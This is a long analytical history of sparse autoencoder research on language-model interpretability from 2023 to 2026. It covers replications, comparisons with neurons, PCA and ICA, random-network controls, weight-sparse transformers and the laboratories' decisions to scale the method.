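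Sharkey, Braun and Millidge listed labels for a random sample of 31 learned features in *Minor sparse coding update* (2023). One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the decimal point in numbers within inequalities. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded to both "Eqs" and fragments of words about the brain, and another that responded to both the token "rational" and the idea of a terrorist. They had not yet compared the features with neurons or random directions, so readers could not tell how much of an improvement the features were.

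Conjecture's code was proprietary, so outside researchers wrote their own. Logan Riggs and his collaborators repeated the synthetic experiments in early June 2023 and shared their code. Two weeks later, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) described applying the same procedure to a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per MLP layer. Training that model took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards.

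The replication explained a diagonal pattern in the original plots, which had suggested that larger dictionaries need a larger L1 coefficient, λ. The Conjecture team had divided the L1 term by the number of learned features, so doubling the dictionary size halved the penalty on each activation, and researchers had to double λ to compensate. Once the replicators removed the division, the same λ worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes. A reader of the Conjecture report had already asked whether the division caused the pattern. Sharkey defended it then as a practical choice, but later called it "pretty silly" because it made good settings harder to find.

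The other puzzle, the poor agreement between dictionaries, arose because the average score combined two groups of learned features. Some had a nearly identical direction in a larger dictionary. For the rest, the best match had a similarity of about 0.25 to 0.4, which is what random directions produced in a simulation. In a dictionary of 512 features, most had a close match. In one of 2,048, most did not, and many of the unmatched ones never activated, but more features matched in total than in the smaller dictionary. A larger dictionary could therefore find more reproducible features and still have a lower average score.

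More training raised the agreement between dictionaries only slowly, so the replication gave mixed support to the idea that undertraining had caused the trouble. The learned features also did not fit the theory well. By a measure of effective number, they drew on about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than the 82 for a random direction, whereas features in the toy networks that computed with superposition tended to use few neurons. Some accounts of MLP layers predict that features in language models will use few neurons too. The agreement between dictionaries showed that the learned features were reproducible, but it can't show whether the model used them.

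### The first comparisons with neurons

In July, Riggs turned to Pythia-70M, one of a family of open language models from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. His *Tentatively Found 600 Monosemantic Features in a Small LM* (2023) presented evidence for more than 600 features in one MLP layer, and he expected that between 8,000 and 16,000 could be learned. The layer has 2,048 neurons, which would mean four to eight features per neuron.

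Reading examples by hand could not show that learned features were better than the alternatives. In June, the replicators had asked for a few thousand dollars to run automated interpretability scores on hundreds of features from each method, at around 20 cents a query. OpenAI then provided GPT-4 credits, and *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023) reported the results later in July. GPT-4 explained each feature from five strongly activating passages, and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's activations. The main score covered predictions on five more strongly activating passages and five random ones, and the comparison used 40 to 150 features per method.

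In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the learned features scored higher than neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while ICA finds directions along which the data look least like random noise. The first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons.

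A learned feature has an advantage over a raw neuron because its bias and ReLU remove weak activations. To check whether this explained the result, the experiment removed the bias from the learned features and added biases to random directions. The learned features still scored higher than the neurons, and the random directions improved little. However, the dictionary had 2,048 features for 2,048 neurons, so the result was evidence for better directions than the neurons, but not for more features than dimensions.

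On the residual stream, the learned features did no better on the main score than the individual entries of the vector. The write-up attributed this to the mix of strongly activating and random passages used for scoring, which can reward vague explanations. Some entries stay high throughout a passage made up mostly of numbers, so an explanation such as "numeric values" scores well. Suppose the activations are 10, 9, 10, 9 in one passage and 0, 1, 0, 1 in another. Predicting 10 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.99, although the prediction misses every change from token to token.

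The learned features did better than every baseline on both strong and random passages when the two were scored separately. The explanation of how the main score can mislead is convincing. But it came after the disappointing result, and it also casts doubt on any favourable result from the same score, so the residual stream needed a new test.

### Cunningham and colleagues' full comparison

In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Riggs and Huben brought this work together in a paper with Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research and supervised the project. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M, with 512 numbers per token, and Pythia-410M, with 1,024. They typically trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card.

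The main comparison used 150 features from each method and dictionaries with an expansion factor of 2. On the score that combines strong and random passages, learned features in the early layers of Pythia-70M were far more interpretable than the entries of the residual stream, random directions, PCA or ICA. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and in the final layer, layer 5, the improvement was minimal. The team suggested that later features might be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the explaining model never saw.

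Absolute scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary, which the team printed without selection, averaged about 0.31. The disappointing July results on the residual stream did not recur, but the paper did not isolate what had changed. Every method scored lower on random passages alone, and the learned features still led, especially in the early layers.

The team also limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the autoencoder. This closed only a small part of the gap, so sparser activation alone doesn't explain the learned features' higher scores. When the team varied the dictionary size, scores stayed similar, even for dictionaries with fewer features than the activation has dimensions. High scores therefore don't require an overcomplete dictionary and can't by themselves confirm superposition. Larger dictionaries did capture more of the activation,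 at about the same interpretability.

The baselines also all decomposed the same trained model. None used an important control, an untrained or scrambled network like the shuffled model that Bricken and colleagues tested soon afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained transformers across model sizes and layers. The September scores are good evidence that sparse autoencoders beat PCA and ICA at finding describable directions, but weaker evidence that the model computes with those directions.

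### A causal test

Cunningham and colleagues tested that second claim by changing features and observing how the model's predictions changed. They used indirect object identification, a task other researchers had already studied closely. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". If Vanessa replaces Bob in the sentence, it should continue with "Vanessa". The team measured how many features they had to edit in the first sentence to make the model predict as it did for the second.

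They first ran Pythia-410M on the Vanessa sentence and recorded the activation c̄ⱼ of every learned feature at each token. They then ran it on the Bob sentence up to the same layer, where each feature had some activation cⱼ, and edited the residual stream:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

The sum covers only the features chosen for editing, and fⱼ is the direction of feature j. If a feature has an activation of 3 on the Bob sentence and 0 on the Vanessa sentence, the edit subtracts three times that feature's direction. The model then finishes its computation from the edited vector. The team used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from those for the Vanessa sentence. An automated search over 50 examples ordered the features so that each additional edit usually brought the predictions closer.

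At layer 11, editing learned features reached the same closeness with fewer edits and smaller changes to the vector than editing principal components. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty also learned its directions from the model's activations but did not have this advantage, so the gain seems to come from sparsity and not just from training an autoencoder.

However, with sparser dictionaries the predictions stayed further from the target, even when every feature was edited. The formula changes only what the dictionary captures, so whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct still comes from the Bob sentence. That remainder evidently contained some of the information needed for the task.

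This is stronger evidence than an interpretability score, because the outcome depends on what the trained model does with the directions. But the test covers one simple task and compares the directions only with those from PCA. The team expected the result to hold for similar tasks because they hadn't trained the dictionary for any particular task, but they called for more work to confirm this.

They also traced a few individual features. One responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's predicted probability that "s" would come next, as in "let's". Other features responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The team had found the first feature by looking for one that responded to apostrophes, so the example doesn't show how common such clean features are. For a feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, they switched off features in the previous layer one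 at a time to see which ones fed it. Repeating this layer by layer gave a tree of causes, an early version of the circuits that the method was supposed to make readable. They also tried to find such links from the weights, without running the model, but found no meaningful ones.

### Limits of the September results

The autoencoder's reconstruction lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted it for the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The model's uncertainty therefore rose from that of a choice among 25 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss increased by ln(40/25), or about 0.47.

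MLP layers were harder to decompose than the residual stream. With the right settings, dictionaries on the residual stream could be at least four times as wide as the activation before features began to die. In MLP layers after the first few, so many features died that sometimes fewer remained than there were neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score. Using separate encoder and decoder weights helped, and the team planned to restart dead features during training, but it had no working solution for the middle and later layers.

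The results also did not settle how many features a model has. The loss had plateaued on synthetic data, and the original hope was that a similar pattern on real data would identify the right settings. Cunningham and colleagues instead found that accuracy fell gradually as the penalty made the dictionary sparser. They took this gradual decline as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists, but noted that confirming this would require many more experiments. If they are right, recovering known features from synthetic data is a poor model of the task, because a language model may have no fixed list of features to recover.

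The paper described the method as scalable and said it required orders of magnitude less computation than training the original models. This is consistent with the December warning about computation, because the dictionaries differed greatly in size. By the earlier formula, an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 2 on the residual stream has at most 4n² weights, a third of a standard transformer layer, and tied weights cut that to a sixth. An expansion factor of 390 would need nearly 200 times as many. The September experiments showed that small dictionaries are useful and take little computation to train, but did not establish how large a dictionary must be to capture most of what a model represents.

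### What early publication was worth

In a later comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey estimated that publishing it had sped up the field by between 0.1 and 4 months. He considered this a success and partial support for Conjecture's criticized policy at the time of releasing quick, unfinished results. The estimate is his own and the range is wide, but a small gain is plausible. Anthropic was already training autoencoders on activations when the report appeared, so its October 2023 paper did not depend on Conjecture for the basic idea.

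The benefit to researchers outside Anthropic is easier to trace. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that Sharkey's study had motivated their own. Within nine months of the release of Sharkey's study, they had reproduced the method, corrected its penalty term and applied it to public models. Their paper passed peer review for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. By then Cunningham was working on the larger problem, and he co-wrote the paper in which Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to one of Anthropic's production models.

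## October 2023: the one-layer model that made the case

On 4 October 2023, a few weeks after Cunningham and colleagues released their results, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a much longer study of one layer in a very small model. They used nearly the same method but tested the learned features in more ways.

By October 2023, Anthropic had tried all three approaches that Elhage and colleagues proposed in the toy-models paper. The team had thought that training models without superposition was the cleanest approach, but it failed for a reason unrelated to superposition.

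### Why Anthropic gave up on sparse architectures

The team trained transformers in which few neurons activate on any token, and in the extreme case only one. A layer with one active neuron per token can't represent features in superposition, because no feature can spread over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

The earlier example with one on/off neuron and four exclusive features shows why. Without the neuron, the model guesses among four tokens, and its loss is ln 4, or 1.39. A neuron that fires for one feature lowers the loss to 0.82, and one that fires for either of two features lowers it to 0.69.

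The two reductions, 0.56 and 0.69, equal the entropy of the neuron's on/off state, which measures how much information the neuron carries. This entropy is largest when the neuron is on half the time. Each feature in language is rare, which strengthens the incentive for one neuron to mark many features. With 1,000 equally common features instead of four, a neuron that marks one of them lowers the loss by about 0.008, while a neuron that marks 500 lowers it by 0.69.

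The result depends on the loss function. If the model instead minimized the squared error between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the two arrangements would tie. Guessing among three tokens gives a squared error of 2/3, so a neuron that marks one feature leaves an average error of ¾ × 2/3 = 1/2. The other arrangement always leaves a guess between two tokens, which also gives 1/2. Language models don't train on squared error, but sparse autoencoders do, and Bricken and colleagues gave this as a reason a dictionary might avoid the sparse models' problem.

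The example also assumes that neurons are scarce. Four neurons could represent the four features separately and bring the loss to zero. The team still concluded from the example and its experiments that changing the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic.

### OpenAI's return to sparse models

Two years later, a team at OpenAI returned to this approach by making the connections sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, tightening the limit as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set a milder limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. Because most connections are absent, the team could make a model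 much wider without adding nonzero weights, which eases the shortage of neurons.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do it with every other component frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

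One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, and a second neuron is positive for one kind and negative for the other. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit works with the rest of the model frozen, and removing circuits like this one from the intact model badly damages performance on their tasks.

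Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model failed on longer lists as they predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting this behavior on new inputs is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible label for a neuron would be.

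The 2023 conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Some components of these circuits respond to a single thing across the whole training set, but others don't, so the models are not fully monosemantic. They are also extremely inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thought them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team called the approach "a very ambitious bet" in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models.

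Gao and colleagues also had preliminary results on a way around the extra compute that sparse training requires. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model that had already been trained, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. Each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's activations. In 2023 Anthropic gave up sparse training as a route to interpretable production models, and OpenAI's results leave that part of the decision looking reasonable. But they also show that Anthropic was too pessimistic about what researchers could learn from sparse training in small models.

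### The model and the dictionary

Bricken and colleagues also rejected the standard dictionary learning algorithms, which find the active features for each data vector separately, either by a greedy search or by solving a simplified version of the problem. The team had doubts about whether these algorithms would scale and about using algorithms stronger than the model itself. It also ran into serious overfitting when it tried several of them.

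The model had one attention block and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, and the team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They expected such a small model to have few enough features that a dictionary small enough to train could cover them. They could also train the model for a very long time, which they hoped would make its representations cleaner. A third advantage was that, with no later layers, the MLP's output feeds almost directly into the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. The team could therefore multiply a feature's direction by the model's output weights to estimate how much the feature raises or lowers each token's score.

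To train the autoencoder, the team collected activation vectors at 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them. Training ran for a million steps and used just over 8 billion of these vectors, each only once. The features looked sharper with more data. At four points during the first 100,000 steps, the team also reset every hidden unit that had stopped firing, pointing it toward an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

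Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that the team analyzed most closely, 168 were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team found almost none of the 292 interpretable, thought they were a by-product of training, and left both groups out of the evaluation. That leaves 3,636 features, or about seven per neuron. When Bricken and colleagues announced the paper, they wrote of more than 4,000 features, a count that includes the excluded ones.

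### Four features chosen for ease of testing

The most thorough evidence concerns four hand-picked features, the first of which is for Arabic script. To avoid relying on impressions, the team wrote a formula that estimates how much more likely a piece of text is to occur in Arabic-script writing than in the training data as a whole. The formula is easy to compute because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters.

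Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent among the weakest activations to 98 percent among those above a value of 5. The feature does not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

The team then tested what the feature does. The tokens whose scores it raises most are Arabic characters and fragments of them. When they removed the feature from the layer's activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its highest observed value, the model produced text that fitted the feature's label, even when the prompt was only the numbers 1 to 10.

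No single neuron corresponds to the Arabic-script feature. The team found only one passage in Arabic script among the 20 strongest examples for every neuron. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity correlates most closely with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would probably have missed the feature.

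To check whether the feature was an accident of one training run, the team trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random start, and trained a dictionary on it. The closest match to the Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with it across 41 million tokens. The other three features gave similar results:

| Feature | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with its closest match in the second model |
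|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64, a way of writing binary data as text | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The low figure for base64 seems to be mostly due to the formula, which also responds to hexadecimal strings. The dictionary has a separate feature for those. The DNA formula was too narrow, and in most cases where it disagreed with the feature, the text was DNA.

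Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose features a formula could recognize. The dictionary also has a feature for text about fantasy games, which no simple formula can recognize. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Typical features are therefore less reproducible than the four examples but much more reproducible than neurons. Both transformers learned from the same text, so matching features might reflect a pattern in that text that any network would pass on, and comparing the two models can't detect this.

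### Scoring the typical feature

To judge ordinary features, Adam Jermyn, one of the team, scored a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he saw examples from across the range of activation strengths and the tokens it makes more likely. He wrote down an interpretation, then scored separate intervals of activation strength against it. The maximum score was 14: three points for confidence, five for fit with the activations, three for fit with the promoted tokens and three for specificity.

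He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about a typical neuron. The test sampled the whole range of activations, which addressed the team's criticism of its earlier SoLU work, where evaluators saw only the strongest ones. As with the Arabic feature, the interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones. The team acknowledged that this could mean the learned directions were slightly wrong.

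The 12-point gap is too large to attribute to one generous scorer, but the scorer was an author of the study, and blinding may have been imperfect. On random text, features were inactive on 88 percent of tokens on average and neurons on only 54 percent, so an experienced reader might often have guessed whether he was scoring a feature or a neuron. Neurons were also an easy baseline, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had compared their features with principal and independent components as well.

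Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation for each unit and then predicted the unit's activations on 540 new tokens. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In the second, Claude read 100 possible next tokens, half of which the unit makes more likely and half of which were random, and judged which ones fitted the explanation. It was right 74 percent of the time on average for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

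The next-token test is more important because the autoencoder trains only on the layer's activations, not on how the model turns them into predictions. If a feature found this way also has a sensible effect on the predictions, the model is probably using it.

However, Claude was given each unit's ten most strongly promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation. The test excluded those ten, but an explanation could still describe the unit's output instead of when it activates. The 74 percent therefore shows that features promote coherent sets of tokens, but it is weaker evidence that those tokens match the text on which the features fire. Claude had the same information when explaining neurons, and those explanations scored lower, so the comparison between features and neurons is sound. The Arabic feature is better evidence of a match between input and output, because the formula defined the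 input side independently.

Even good features could together account for little of what the layer does. With the same sparsity penalty, increasing the number of features from 4,096 to 131,072 raised the loss recovered from 79 to 94.5 percent. This 32-fold increase cut the unrecovered share from 21 to 5.5 percent, a little less than fourfold.

A stricter test than loss recovered would replace every activation with the one Claude predicts from the written explanation, and measure how well the model still works. Bricken and colleagues did not run this test, which they estimated would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens.

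Features also affect one another through the text the model generates. One feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, while another fires on underscores and makes capitals more likely, so together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In a larger dictionary, a chain of features reproduces part of a standard phrase from software licences. The team compared these systems to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. These systems are not circuits in the usual sense, because their features are connected only by the tokens the model generates.

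### The shuffled network

A sparse autoencoder could find tidy features just because text is tidy. The control with shuffled weights tests this, because shuffling keeps every individual weight but destroys the arrangement the model learned.

The appendix explains how the shuffled network's features got the higher median automated score. Some fire on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", even at their weakest activations. The others fire on scattered parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as code, and the team could make little sense of them. When the team left out single-token features, the real model's features scored higher than the shuffled network's, which did about as well as ordinary polysemantic neurons. The real model's features also scored higher when people rated them.

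The shuffled network was almost certain to score at chance on the next-token test because its output weights are random too, so its result is mainly a check that the test works. The comparison with neurons in the trained model is more informative. The median score was 74 percent for features and 53 percent for those neurons.

The control doesn't undermine the Arabic feature the way it undermines the automated activation score. After shuffling, two Arabic tokens have no more in common than any other two, so a feature that covers the whole script and also promotes Arabic characters would be unlikely to arise by chance.

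### Random transformers of realistic size

The shuffled network had one layer, and few later studies repeated the check on larger models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version, released in January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title reflects a narrower claim.

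They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model at the start of its training. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that the model first assigns to each token. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so the same token never produced the same vector twice.

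For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model wrote an explanation and then judged whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens in new text. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

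The noise control suggests that sparse autoencoders need each token to have a consistent vector to produce explainable features. Heap and colleagues give a short argument for why random weights may then be enough. Suppose an activation is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds the few active strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same strengths are now active along the directions in WD, where an autoencoder may be able to find them. In toy experiments, a small random network with ReLUs also made its inputs look sparser. The team did not establish which of these effects dominates in real transformers.

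They did find a measure that separates trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stays low, because most features respond to one token or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same difference with their shuffled network.

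Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study as finding that automated scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers, but the study's appendix reports the opposite for the median score. Human judgment, the next-token test, and the comparison without single-token features did separate the two. The mistake is easy to make from the main text alone, which describes the shuffled network's features as hard to interpret and omits the median score.

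Neither control shows that features from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. But an average interpretability score needs to be compared with the score from a random network. Bricken and colleagues had such a network in October 2023, and its result was a reason to distrust the easiest measure the field had for comparing large dictionaries.

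### Random dictionaries on a trained model

A different control keeps the trained language model and randomizes parts of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

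The soft-frozen dictionaries nearly matched fully trained ones. On an interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.88 and the fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90. In one comparison, they explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, while fully trained dictionaries explained 85 percent. They did at least as well on a causal test, in which researchers edit features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

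These soft-frozen features could still learn a good deal. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Dictionaries with truly random parts did worse on most tests. They explained about 60 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the causal test, where fully trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74. With random encoders, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. But the best single feature in a dictionary with random directions identified a topic or a language as well as the best one in a trained dictionary, scoring 0.70, because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

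Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the kind of synthetic test that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had introduced, with 32 features per dimension instead of two. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four modern designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The test was severe, because the data had 100 dimensions and the compressed-sensing formula, with its constant set to one, requires about 101 for 20 active features out of 3,200. Still, the result shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and miss most of the features that produced them.

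The team presents all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. For the one-layer study, the criticism weakens the argument that good average scores show the directions are correct. It applies less to the Arabic feature, because the evidence there comes from several specific tests of one direction.

### A replication and the authors' own doubts

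Neel Nanda, whom the Anthropic team invited to comment, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model, and a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. He also found that 92 percent of the feature directions he examined were spread over many neurons, which supports the claim that the method finds more than cleaner versions of individual neurons. But more than half of his features fired very rarely, and almost all of those had nearly the same encoder direction. On one input, 95 percent of them fired together. The direction reappeared when training began from different random starts, and Nanda could not work out what it meant. A count of learned features can therefore overstate how many separate things a dictionary has found.

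Bricken and colleagues were cautious about how far their results would generalize. The nearly direct path from the MLP layer to the output made features easy to test, but it also made them more likely to be simple directions in this model than in a deep one. They cited Cunningham and colleagues' work on models with several layers as reassurance. They also had not found every feature in their own small model, since larger dictionaries kept splitting broad features into narrower ones and adding rarer ones.

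The team also had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They had hoped to use a measure from information theory that rates dictionaries by how compactly they describe the activations. But dictionaries with hundreds of features active on each token could score better than much sparser ones, and the scores did not generally match the team's impression of which features made sense. Instead, they read features by hand, checked reconstruction error, counted how often each feature fired, and tested the method on toy data with known answers.

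## Late 2023 to spring 2024: the evidence available when laboratories chose to scale

When Anthropic announced the one-layer study in October 2023, it wrote that it felt, for the first time, that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". Its next challenge was to apply the method to frontier models, the most capable of the day, which are many times larger and much more complicated. The statement was in effect a case for investment, because money and staff can usually overcome an engineering obstacle but may not overcome a scientific one.

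Bricken and colleagues were more guarded in the paper. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact. But they thought that finding similar features in separately trained models suggested that features exist beyond any one model.

### The premises behind the statement

Engineering is the main obstacle only if several premises hold. The method must find structure that the model really has, and it must do so in models with many layers. Its results must improve with more data and larger dictionaries, at a cost a laboratory can afford, and its output must be useful. The table lists the evidence on each premise as of October 2023, most of it from Conjecture's experiments, the study by Cunningham and colleagues, and the one-layer study.

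| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method finds real structure | The Arabic-script feature passed several specific tests and had a close match in a second model | A shuffled network got a higher median automated score, and no metric could replace human judgment | Recovery of features that researchers had already found in a trained model by other means |
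| It works beyond one layer | Features in two Pythia models were easier to describe than the alternatives, and editing them changed predictions as intended | The advantage shrank in later layers, and many features died in the middle and later MLP layers | The one-layer study's detailed tests, repeated on a deep model |
| It improves with data and size | Features looked sharper with more data, and larger dictionaries preserved more of the model's predictions | Each further gain took a much larger dictionary | Measurements of how both reconstruction and interpretability change with size, on several models |
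| The cost is bearable | Small dictionaries took less than an hour to train on one graphics card | Two groups had warned that a dictionary might cost more to train than the model it describes | An estimate of how many features a large model needs |
| The output will be useful | Raising a feature's activation changed the one-layer model's text in the expected way | Nothing direct, but the main studies included no practical task on which features competed with a simpler method | A comparison with linear probes, prompting or another cheap method on a task that matters |

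Only the premises about size and cost were mainly engineering questions. Whether the method found real structure and whether anyone could use the result were still scientific questions that a bigger computing budget alone would not answer.

Bricken and colleagues defined what would make a set of features useful for interpreting a layer, which makes the gap in the evidence on usefulness easy to miss. A person should be able to say when each feature is active, the feature's later effects should make sense and fit that description, and the features together should explain a significant part of what the layer does. The team expected a set that met these conditions to let researchers watch for a particular feature, change the model's behaviour predictably, or design inputs that trigger a given output. But a set could meet the conditions without helping anyone do any of these things better than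 they could with existing tools.

In September 2023, two of the method's developers had already suggested the missing comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, Riggs and Ewart (2023) proposed finding features related to truth, deception and sycophancy, and asked whether these generalize better than baselines. A simple version would train a linear probe on labelled true and false statements about one subject, use the same labels to choose the best learned feature, and test which works better on a new subject. Small models would be enough to test simpler properties, such as whether a film review is favourable. Testing deception may need a larger model, and so a larger dictionary, if small models have no clear concept of it.

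The plan also required all five premises to be true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The 80 percent figure is invented and the premises aren't independent, but the example shows how a researcher could reasonably believe each premise and still doubt the plan.

### How Anthropic staged its investment

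According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024), the interpretability team did not know whether sparse autoencoders would work when it started on them. As experiments succeeded, the team became more confident and built better infrastructure, which allowed larger experiments. This cycle continued up to the large dictionaries that the company announced in May 2024. Because many research ideas fail, the team did not invest more heavily in the infrastructure for an idea "until we see success". For example, it first shuffled its training data with a method that was quick to write but scaled poorly, and replaced that method only after a shuffle took days.

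By June 2024 the team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers.

This account comes from a recruiting post for engineers, written after the fact. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the path as orderly and engineering as the bottleneck. The post doesn't say what counted as success, what result would have stopped the work, or how much the work cost. The general pattern is still believable because the published dictionaries did grow in steps, but the post can't show how strictly the team judged its results at each step.

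According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team had 17 members in April 2024 and had hired ten people during 2023. It grew quickly while all its published dictionaries still came from small models. Not all the new staff worked on sparse autoencoders, because the team also had groups studying attention and circuits. It was setting up a smaller group to work on model architectures that would be easier to interpret, which slightly reduced its reliance on sparse autoencoders. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who announced that group, thought that early work on architecture might save a lot of interpretability work.

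The team estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, so Anthropic employed about a third of it. One company's choice of method therefore had a large effect on what the field studied.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined

Anthropic chose to scale for safety reasons. It called interpretability one of its "longest-term research bets" and hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside.

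OpenAI's work came from the interpretability group of its Superalignment team, which the company had set up to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The group's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that because language models learn many concepts, an autoencoder has to be very large "to recover all relevant features". Researchers had found it hard to study how autoencoders change as they grow, because they had to balance reconstruction against sparsity and because many features stopped activating. The group wanted a reliable way to train large autoencoders.

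In a discussion under the paper's announcement, a co-author explained the motive more informally, hoping that a good training recipe would let researchers "bump into the limitations faster" and spend less time wondering whether a disappointing result came from a badly trained autoencoder. Two possible limitations were already apparent. The method might not suit some kinds of information, such as features arranged in a circle, and autoencoders on the residual stream were not quite the right tool for finding circuits.

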